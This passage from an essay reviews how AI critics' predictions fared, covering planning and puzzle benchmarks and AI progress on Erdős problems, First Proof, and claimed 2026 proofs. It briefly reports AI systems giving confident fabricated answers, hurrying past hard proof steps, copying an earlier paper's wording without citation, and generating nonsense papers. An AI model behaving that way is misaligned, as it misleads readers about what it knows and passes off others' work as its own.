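Caplan's bet is the clearest example of relying on a failed test alone. Caplan, an economist with a long record of winning public bets, offered this one after ChatGPT got a D on his midterm. He had graded the exam fairly, so the D was sound evidence of ChatGPT's ability, but it was very poor evidence of how models would perform over the next six years, and he had no theory of why a later one should fail.

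Marcus chose his tasks more carefully. Most of those in his offer to Musk require long, reliable work or physical skill, which a single lucky answer cannot demonstrate. The ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, also include writing of prizewinning quality and a Nobel-worthy discovery. Marcus can win that bet even if AI improves enormously, so a win would not show that his criticism of GPT-3 was a good prediction. The ten-to-one odds in Marcus's favour show that Brundage was very confident.

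### Where the critics stand now

Marcus's position has changed less than the models have. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he called it "just the latest incremental advance" in *GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. In about an hour of trying it out, he found that it got several of his first questions right but did badly when he experimented with images. He said his most mistaken prediction was that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable. A few months later, in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, he described himself as "at least modestly bullish on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) but did not expect it to come from language models.

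Bender still objects to describing AI with terms such as "reasoning" and "understanding". In 2026 she called AI a "parlor trick" and suggested that when testers think they see reasoning, there may be "a mismatch between what the system is doing" and how they interpret it. Much of this dispute is again about definitions. But she also writes that working out what a pronoun refers to "in the general case requires understanding the meaning of the text". If that is a claim about what programs can do, DeBERTa's 96% on Winograd schemas counts against it, unless the remaining cases are very different. A higher score would make no difference if her claim is about what should be called understanding.

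LeCun has kept his general view and stopped relying on such easy examples. He said that reaching human-level intelligence by training only on text is "never going to happen", according to *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's March 2024 episode *Yann Lecun*, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. That is about fifty times the roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text that a language model trains on, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. The comparison is weaker than it looks because most of what the eye sees stays the same from one moment to the next, while text is dense with information. It also has little bearing on today's leading models, which learn from images and from practice on tasks as well as from text.

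### What the critics had right

The complaint from the early tests that has held up best is that GPT-3 hardly ever admitted ignorance. When Lacker asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it named Queen Elizabeth I. Summers-Stay compared it to an improvising actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know. Marcus and Davis concluded that "you can never really trust what it says".

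Much stronger models rarely make the kind of mistake Marcus and Davis listed, but they still produce guesses when they lack the information to answer. Marcus and Davis were therefore right that fluency and size alone would not make a model trustworthy.

Their explanation, that GPT-3 was unreliable because it learned about words and not about the world, is more doubtful. GPT-3 could sometimes reject a nonsense question when the prompt invited it to, so learning from words did not by itself force it to guess. Reliability probably also depends on how a company trains a model to respond when it is unsure, and the company can change that without giving up language models.

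### Which verdicts were blind spots

LeCun's prediction about the table is the clearest case. Just before giving the example, he said that people had spent 30 years on approaches like Cyc, Douglas Lenat's hand-written database of common-sense facts, and that this was "basically hopeless". Most AI researchers agreed with him about Cyc. He then applied the lesson to language models, although nobody has to write down each fact for them, which was the most important difference here. His prediction could be checked and it underestimated language models, so this blind spot is documented. Cyc was probably not the main cause, because he also had a general theory about how little information text contains.

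Caplan's bet is linked just as directly to a failed test, and the result came even faster, but he is not an expert on AI. Marcus and Davis are a more mixed case. They wrote that an earlier critique of GPT-2 had "prefigured" all of GPT-3's failures, so they openly used one debunking to interpret the next system. But they also tested GPT-3 and were right that it was unreliable. They went too far when they inferred from its failures that it had learned only correlations between words, because about 80 hand-picked prompts could not establish that.

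Bender and Koller's argument caused underestimates of later models mainly among the people who cited it. The papers that Bowman collected document the link, but most of them only implied that models would perform badly, so it is hard to say how wrong they were. The link is plausible for Chomsky, who had doubted statistical models of language since 1957 and argued along similar lines in 2023, but he and his co-authors did not cite the old argument as their reason.

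The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that superintelligence will soon transform the world, but he now treats several of these verdicts as mistakes a careful sceptic should avoid. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he rules out both dismissing today's systems as stochastic parrots and denying that AI can do things it already does or "is clearly on track to be able to do". This rule is harder to follow for what AI is on track to do than for what it already does. In June 2022, Davis and Marcus had just measured an improvement of five percentage points in two years, and nothing in their table showed that GPT-3's successors were on track to do much better.

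## Puzzle tests of reasoning models

GPT-4 avoided most of the mistakes on the critics' old lists, but it might have done so by recalling similar questions and answers from its training text. From 2023 to 2025, many researchers argued that language models recite memorized solutions rather than reason. They tested this by altering familiar problems so that a remembered solution would no longer fit, much as Niven and Kao had altered their test of arguments. During the same period, companies began to release reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer.

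### Stacking blocks before and after o1

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built PlanBench, a benchmark for planning, in 2022. In its best-known task, Blocksworld, the model receives a description of stacked blocks and has to list the moves that lead to a given arrangement. The main set contains 600 problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. A disguised version replaces the words for the actions and arrangements with unrelated ones but keeps the logic. A classical planner, a program that searches for a plan using formal rules, performs the same on both versions, but a system that relies on text about stacked blocks in its training data should fail on the disguised one.

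Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported these scores for prompts with no worked example:

| System | Ordinary problems | Disguised problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 100% | 100% |

No ordinary language model reached 5% on the disguised problems, even with a worked example. GPT-4 scored only 10% when the prompt explained how to reverse the disguise. This was good evidence that these models had no general method of planning. Valmeekam and colleagues called them "approximate retrievers" and had argued that such models were unlikely to become good planners.

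OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week and wrote that it seemed to have been trained as "an approximate reasoner", a description they kept in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). But o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When they gave it 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as impossible and produced a full plan for 54. It cost about $42 per hundred problems, while the planning program Fast Downward solved each one in a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

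### New names, new numbers and irrelevant details

GSM8K is a public benchmark of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems, so its test questions may have been in a model's training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by researchers at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates with gaps for names and numbers. The researchers filled in each template 50 different ways and tested 25 models on the new problems. They also wrote harder versions with extra clauses that changed the answer, and another version with a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

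| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data and were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning". The results from changing names and numbers are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and with only 100 original problems, luck can easily move a score by three or four points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the smaller, openly available models and accounted for differences in difficulty between problems. Only eight models showed a statistically significant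 change. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, and accounting for that removed the effect in four of the eight.

Other statisticians had raised a similar objection, and Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a revised version. They accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. But they argue that anyone who truly understands a problem will solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so the variation is a sign that the models' understanding is incomplete. This fairly describes an ideal reasoner. People make mistakes too, though Mirzadeh and colleagues expect them to do so very rarely on sums this easy.

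The irrelevant clauses are much better evidence. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Seeing eight solved versions of the same problem first hardly helped most models.

A pupil might also assume that every detail in a school problem matters, and the study did not test the questions on people. But that assumption does not excuse all the mistakes. One problem listed today's prices and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. The task was to work out what Liam should pay now, but o1-preview took 10% off the bill.

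### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, four of the six researchers behind GSM-Symbolic and two colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both collapsed to almost zero on large ones. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

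One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves this takes, then:

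M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Ten discs therefore need 1,023 moves. The study counted a solution as correct only if every move was legal and the stack ended up on the right peg. Suppose a solver knows the method but gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the ten-disc puzzle without an error is 0.999 to the power of 1,023, or about 36%. The table shows how quickly this chance falls.

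| Discs | Moves | Chance of no error at 99.9% per move | Chance of no error at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically zero |

A solver's score can thus fall from nearly perfect to near zero without any change in what it understands. When only a perfect solution counts, one wrong move in a thousand scores the same as complete ignorance, so the collapse alone cannot show that a model failed to understand the puzzle.

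However, the calculation does not prove that slips caused the failures, and the study's details fit that explanation badly. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would get almost half of its five-disc solutions wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got nearly all of them right, so its error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

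Raju and Netrapalli (2026) agree that independent errors with a fixed rate do not fit the data well. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, they propose instead that small inaccuracies in how the network picks out the relevant part of a long text add up until they produce a wrong output. They gave Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 a simple rule for every move of a ten-disc puzzle, which left nothing to work out, yet accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew. The collapse followed the curve that their error model predicts. That curve has two adjustable numbers and could fit many patterns, but the experiment does show that a model can fail this puzzle even when solving it takes no insight.

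Shojaee and colleagues had obtained a similar result but drew the opposite conclusion. Giving the models a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not delay the collapse. They took this as a further sign of weak reasoning, because following a method should be easier than finding one. The result is equally consistent with the view that the models could already produce the method but lost track of the steps while carrying it out. Supplying a method for a puzzle about jumping checkers also brought no improvement, but that method was to try moves and go back after a dead end, which leaves most of the search to the solver.

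### The rebuttals and the replies

The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to The Decoder, he later described the comment as a joke full of errors, but many people had taken it seriously, and one of its objections was correct.

That objection concerned the river-crossing puzzle. Several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted every failure to solve it against the models. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeated the experiments, confirmed that some of the set-ups were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues dropped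 the impossible set-ups from their revised paper, but they explained this as a change in the puzzle's dynamics and did not say that those set-ups had been unsolvable.

The models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, so the correction matters less than it seems. Three pairs need only 11 crossings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made an illegal move by about the fourth crossing. Slips in a long list of moves cannot explain this, because a solver would have to get about a third of its moves wrong to succeed only 1% of the time over 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training, and models that relied heavily on familiar solutions would be expected to fail on such a puzzle.

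Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of space to write out their Tower of Hanoi solutions. The first version of the comment overestimated the length of a solution. In the corrected version, a move takes about ten tokens (words or parts of words), so the study's limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 discs, but most models failed before nine. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports the same failures when no answer was cut off. Lawsen then proposed that the models had chosen to stop early, and quoted one saying it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures on the largest puzzles, but it does not explain a wrong move at step 50.

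Lawsen's last argument was that models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves, if they were allowed to write a program that prints the moves. Several did so with high accuracy, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test step-by-step reasoning, just as a teacher might ask students to solve an integral by hand even though software can solve it. Lawrence Chan, another AI researcher, asked why anyone should judge a model without its tools. His objection is reasonable if the question is what the system can do. But the program is in many textbooks, so a model could probably write it correctly from memory. The test therefore shows that the models could produce the method, but not whether they could have worked it out without having seen it.

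### Newer models on the same puzzles

Results on block-stacking puzzles have changed the most. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new planning tasks of eight kinds, including block problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The latest version of the paper includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in 2026.

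| System | Ordinary tasks solved (of 360) | Disguised tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, far more than the 1,023 moves for ten discs. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the type of task through the disguise, which may have helped it. But it never recognised four of the types, and in those the disguise made it fail only seven of the 141 tasks it had solved before. It is hard to see how a system could do this by reciting. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a smaller open model, QwQ-32B, also does well on disguised block problems, usually after 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of working.

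In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 48 out of 48 very hard block problems. Fast Downward, which had solved every problem in the 2024 test, solved 13 of them within five minutes. The researchers had chosen problems that would strain classical planners, so the comparison is unfair to Fast Downward, but GPT-5.2's perfect score is still impressive.

Progress on the Apple puzzles is less even. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models still collapse as the river crossing puzzle gets larger, though Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro do not. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. The system splits the task into single moves and has several runs of a language model vote on each. This shows that engineers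 can control the slips, but not that one model working alone would avoid them.

The finding about irrelevant details still stands, because Długosz and colleagues did not retest it and their statistics do not affect drops of 15 to 60 points. But the newest model in the original results is o1-preview, so those results give little idea of how often a 2026 model would be misled by irrelevant details. Other findings still hold in a weaker form. Familiar words still help even the best planners a little, and models still lose accuracy on long, repetitive lists. Language models also use vastly more computing power than a classical planner to produce the same plan.

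### Forecasts from the Apple papers

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Gary Marcus went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He noted that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, and wrote that if expensive models could not do it, the chances that "models like Claude or o3" would reach artificial general intelligence seemed "truly remote". He admitted that many people also fail with eight discs. Willison thought the Shojaee paper got far more attention than it deserved, largely because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

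Marcus's forecast is still unresolved, but the argument for it was poor. If a program from 1957 can solve the puzzle, solving it doesn't require general intelligence, and failing at it is weak evidence of how close a system is to having it. Eleven months after the paper appeared, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which it could not have done by repeating a known solution.

Marcus named the paper as the reason for his forecast, so the link between the debunking and the forecast is documented. It is not yet a blind spot, because nobody can say the forecast was too low until the question of general intelligence is settled. The suggestion of fundamental barriers looks more doubtful, at least for planning, where GPT-5 and its rivals made large gains within a year. But Shojaee and colleagues wrote "may" and based their view on new tests of current models, not on an old result.

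Valmeekam and colleagues had reported for two years that language models could not plan, so they had the most to lose from o1. They recognized its improvement because they ran the same test on it in its first week and changed how they described the model when the score changed. Their verdict on ordinary language models has held up fairly well. GPT-4.1, released in 2025 without training for long chains of reasoning, solved only 20 of the 360 planning tasks, and none when the tasks were disguised.

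## The Erdős problems and research mathematics

Unsolved problems in mathematics seem to test reasoning better than puzzles with known solutions, which a model can reproduce from memory. But it is hard to be sure that a problem is unsolved, and in late 2025 people mistook solved problems for unsolved ones more than once. A year later, AI had helped to solve two of the most famous problems in mathematics.

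### Two false claims and a true one

Kevin Weil's October 2025 post was a less precise version of one by the mathematician Mark Sellke. According to eWeek, Sellke had written that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made "significant partial progress" on eleven others. Weil called the ten "previously unsolved" and said they had been open for decades. After Thomas Bloom's correction, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun mocked OpenAI for believing its own hype. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake.

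GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding papers that Bloom, who knows these problems as well as anybody, had missed. Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, thought literature searches like this were the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

The same mistake soon happened again. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers. He and Liam Price had obtained it from GPT-5.2, and they believed this was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. According to Quanta Magazine, Barreto admitted that he had "fallen for this twice" and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

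Anyone who announces the solution of an open problem is claiming both that the proof is correct and that nobody found one earlier. In the October and December announcements, the second claim was false. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can verify that a proof is correct but not that it is new. To establish that, somebody has to search the literature, and Erdős alone wrote more than 1,000 papers.

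By 4 January 2026, ten days after the mistake over problem 333, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others. Barreto used a tool called Aristotle to check the logic, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

When AI systems succeeded, they were still usually finding existing solutions, as Bloom's correction had described. That January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's site. The model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so about two-thirds of its successes were literature searches. In May, another DeepMind team solved nine of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. The two success rates are not directly comparable because the second team attempted only problems already written in formal logic.

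### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a test designed to prevent this mistake. It consists of ten questions from their own research. They had already proved the answers but had not published them, so a model could not look them up. Most of the questions were lemmas, intermediate steps toward a larger theorem. Anyone could try them for a week. The results below come from Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

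| Who tried | Problems apparently solved, out of ten |
|---|---|
| The best public models, in the team's own tests | 2 |
| Public models, including systems that outsiders built from them | 3 |
| OpenAI | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 6, one of them disputed |
| Everyone combined | up to 8 |

This first round was an informal experiment. Google said no human had intervened in its system's work, but nobody outside the company could check this, and the organisers did not grade the answers. The models also produced what Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They would overstate the published results they cited, or make a crucial mistake that was hard to spot in a long calculation.

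The organisers ran the second round themselves, and about 30 specialists refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four systems, all using publicly available models, solved seven of ten new problems between them, counting answers that needed only minor corrections. One system solved a problem about equations with random noise using an approach that the problem's author had not thought of and that impressed the referees. No system made real progress on a problem in metric geometry.

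The preparations for that round show how much results depend on elicitation. In late April the problems' authors tried them on strong public models with a 30-minute limit. The models solved none, so a report based on that trial alone would have scored public AI at zero out of ten. The systems tested about a month later had up to 24 hours. Three were programs that call a model many times and check its work, and the fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a stronger model that the authors had been unable to include in April.

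The referees also complained that the systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and hurry past the hardest one, sometimes with a remark about "standard arguments". Three systems solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question. Several of the answers to that problem copied the earlier paper's wording and labels without citing it, which the referees would have called plagiarism in a human. This was a milder form of what happened in October, since the systems did best when something close to the answer was already in print.

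### From the unit distance conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

The unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart, was a much harder test than a lemma. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 such pairs. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid does slightly better, with at least

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a positive constant. As n grows, the fraction c/log log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent gets closer and closer to 1. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must approach 1 for every arrangement. In May 2026 OpenAI's model found arrangements of more and more points for which it stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

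The model built them using algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem before. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Mathematicians improved on the result within weeks.

In July the AI model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. A map's partial derivatives determine a number at each point, called the Jacobian determinant. According to the conjecture, if this number is nonzero and the same everywhere, other polynomials can undo the map. A counterexample is easy to check by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Discovering the counterexample was hard,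 and one mathematician quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* warned that it had taken more than a one-line prompt. Gowers said that every problem AI had previously solved outside his own field had been too obscure for him to know about.

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, including solutions to three Erdős problems. Bloom called them "big news" but rejected talk of AI replacing mathematicians, because the system had drawn on more than a century of theory, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026). The system's reliance on that theory is a good reason to credit earlier mathematicians, but a weaker reason to expect that AI will keep needing new ones, since every mathematician relies on it too.

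The first of the Millennium Prize Problems came next. These are seven questions that each carry a prize of $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the computing cost at $15 million or more. The 166-page solution built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, disputed OpenAI's account of who had contributed what.

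The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that all the function's nontrivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane. Mathematicians had long known that every such zero is within 1/2 of the line, and AI had recently reduced that bound to 3/8. Alpöge, working with Claude, proved that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line.

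He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. This time, nobody had to worry that an overlooked paper, like the one from 1977, already contained the proof. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates predicted that people would remember this as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking.

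### Who corrected a claim and who inferred a limit

Most of the experts who commented in October 2025 only corrected a false claim. Bloom explained what "open" meant on his site. Hassabis and LeCun criticised how OpenAI had behaved. The user who found the 1977 paper at Christmas supplied a reference. None of these remarks contained a prediction, so the results of 2026 do not count against them.

Tao thought AI was most valuable for saving time on tedious work rather than for solving the toughest open problems, though he acknowledged isolated progress on difficult questions. This was accurate in October 2025. It would have been a serious underestimate if he had meant it as a forecast for the following summer, but he was talking about the most immediate use.

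By May 2026 Bloom had also told Physics World that AI seemed much better at some kinds of mathematics than others, and that to the best of his knowledge it "hasn't done anything interesting in category theory", a highly abstract field. Because he named the field and said he was speaking only from what he knew, it is easy to notice when his statement stops being true.

Parmy Olson's column is the clearest case of a commentator taking the October correction as a sign of where AI was heading. Olson also changed the facts slightly, so that Weil's careless post became evidence of a defect in the model. Olson wrote that GPT-5 had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own", but in Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references and Weil had presented them as new solutions.

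Journalists faced the same choice again in August 2026. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and reported that it had failed but had proved something new about the distribution of primes along the way. Some people evidently overestimated the result, because Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* began by explaining that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The article was right to correct them, and it also quoted the number theorist James Maynard, who thought the new result seemed to supply a real idea. But a reader who took the headline to mean that the hypothesis was beyond AI turned out to be wrong about three months later, when the proof appeared.

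Even people who follow AI closely were surprised. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls a dinner on 19 November where someone asked him how much longer AI would need to prove the hypothesis, and suggested several more years. Aaronson replied that one could no longer be sure of such things, and he woke the next morning to the news that AI had apparently proved it.

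### Daniel Litt's forecasts

Litt is the best-documented expert in this case, because he made checkable forecasts, revised them in public and explained what he had got wrong. He works in algebraic geometry and number theory, and people generally saw him as a sceptic who pushed back against hype. His main judgements were these:

| When | Judgement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Offered 3:1 odds against AI writing top-level papers by itself by 2030 | He conceded in August 2026 |
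| July 2025 | An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon | Alpöge and Claude proved it 16 months later |
| Before First Proof | Perhaps one Millennium problem at most would fall in ten years, and none to AI alone | Two had fallen by November 2026, both to people and AI together |
| February 2026 | Weakly expected models to solve two or three of the ten First Proof problems | They solved six to eight |

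The bet was with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Besiroglu put up $250 and Litt $750. If p is the probability that Besiroglu wins, Litt's average gain in dollars is

250 × (1 − p) − 750 × p = 250 − 1,000p

This is positive only if p is below 25%, so the odds made sense for someone who thought AI's chance was lower than that. Litt later treated 25% as roughly his estimate. The terms required the AI to work autonomously and cost no more than about $100,000 a paper. It also had to produce papers as good as those in the *Annals* of 2025 repeatedly, so a single lucky counterexample would not have counted.

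The remark about the Riemann hypothesis came two days after OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Litt pointed out that contestants have about an hour and a half for each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. Willison (2025) reproduces the whole comment, which is more cautious than the line people remember. Litt wrote that the obstacles might fall soon, or might already have fallen, and warned only against reading too much into recent progress.

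Litt gave his fullest reasons in an interview with Epoch AI, apparently recorded in the months before First Proof. Whenever he thought about an open problem, he first asked the models for ideas, which were "almost always nonsense". He thought the models could not get to know a new mathematical object by playing with it over months, as people do. He had not seen them produce any new definitions or techniques. He gave a 15% chance that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years, by adapting a proof that André Weil had found for a related problem.

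He also had a good argument for discounting high benchmark scores. Solving a hard problem often requires an intermediate fact that somebody has already published. A person who doesn't know the fact has to work it out, which takes skill, but a model that has absorbed the whole literature can recall it. The same problem therefore tests reasoning in a person but mostly memory in a model. He said that anyone who scored as well as the models on Epoch AI's hardest problems would probably be a very successful researcher, which the models were not.

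That argument was sound about what the scores measured, and the models did lack much of what a mathematician has. But Litt overestimated how much this would hold them back, because he assumed they would need the missing skills before they could do important research. In August 2026, he told Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that some of those skills had been easier to acquire than he expected and others had turned out to be unnecessary. Models, he said, were so strong in other areas that they could "substitute for the missing ones". He had also imagined that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he said was "definitely not true".

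### How Litt explained the mistake

First Proof changed Daniel Litt's mind well before the famous results. In an essay that February, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he said that he now expected to lose the bet. He thought he had been poorly calibrated about existing models, "let alone near-future models", and that this showed more in the mood of his comments than in their content.

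Litt also described a pattern that makes real progress easy to dismiss. Somebody announces an exaggerated result, critics debunk it, and the claimant partly retreats. What remains may still be impressive, but people remember the exaggeration. The October episode fits this pattern well. GPT-5 had made ten successful literature searches, some of which found work a specialist had missed, but hardly anyone talked about them after the posts were gone.

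Litt's guess that two or three problems would be solved almost exactly matches what the public models achieved on First Proof. The extra solutions came from OpenAI and Google, which may have used better models, more computing or, in the worst case, undisclosed help from people. Litt could try only the public models. He judged those fairly accurately but underestimated what companies had not yet released. Four months later, public systems did about as well on the second batch.

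In the Epoch AI interview, Litt had also warned against a habit among mathematicians that resembles the AI effect. When a model solves a problem, they say that the problem must have been easy, so nobody needs to change their mind. Litt admitted that this is sometimes true, but suggested asking instead whether one would be excited if a person had found the same proof. Aaronson complained in September about people who say they will reconsider when AI does some particular thing, then name a new thing once it has. Litt did not do this. He conceded before any AI-generated paper had appeared in the *Annals*, although he could have waited until 2030. By September, in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he took it as a premise that AI would soon be far better than people at most or all of mathematics.

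### The case for suspicion

A fair assessment of the sceptics also has to count the proofs that failed. In September and October 2025, Litt counted 12 or 13 new papers in algebraic geometry that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, in the title or abstract. All but one were nonsense, and their style made him confident that language models had written them. Before such models existed, he could spot a worthless paper in ten seconds, but now he needed minutes because the introductions read well.

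The problem continued as the models improved. Bloom complained to Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 or 200 pages whose proofs an AI had found, checked and written up, and which no human had read or ever would. In late 2025, a mathematician could have ignored every such paper and missed almost nothing.

The corrections also improved the evidence. After the embarrassment over problem 333, Barreto asked for better literature searches, and the solution to 728 was more believable because people had looked for an earlier proof and found none. The organisers of First Proof ran the systems themselves in the second round because nobody could verify the companies' claims in the first. By the time of the Riemann proof, mathematicians had a routine for checking a result that no person could read.

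### How strong is the link?

The October correction cannot explain Litt's bet or his remark about the Riemann hypothesis, which both came before it. It could plausibly have influenced his low expectation for First Proof. That expectation was checkable and turned out to be too low, and the systems had improved since October in ways that mattered. Litt blamed a climate of hype and correction for making results easy to dismiss, but he did not single out Bloom's correction, and his own failed attempts to get ideas from the models would have been reason enough to expect little. His blind spot was small, since he held the expectation weakly and corrected it within weeks.

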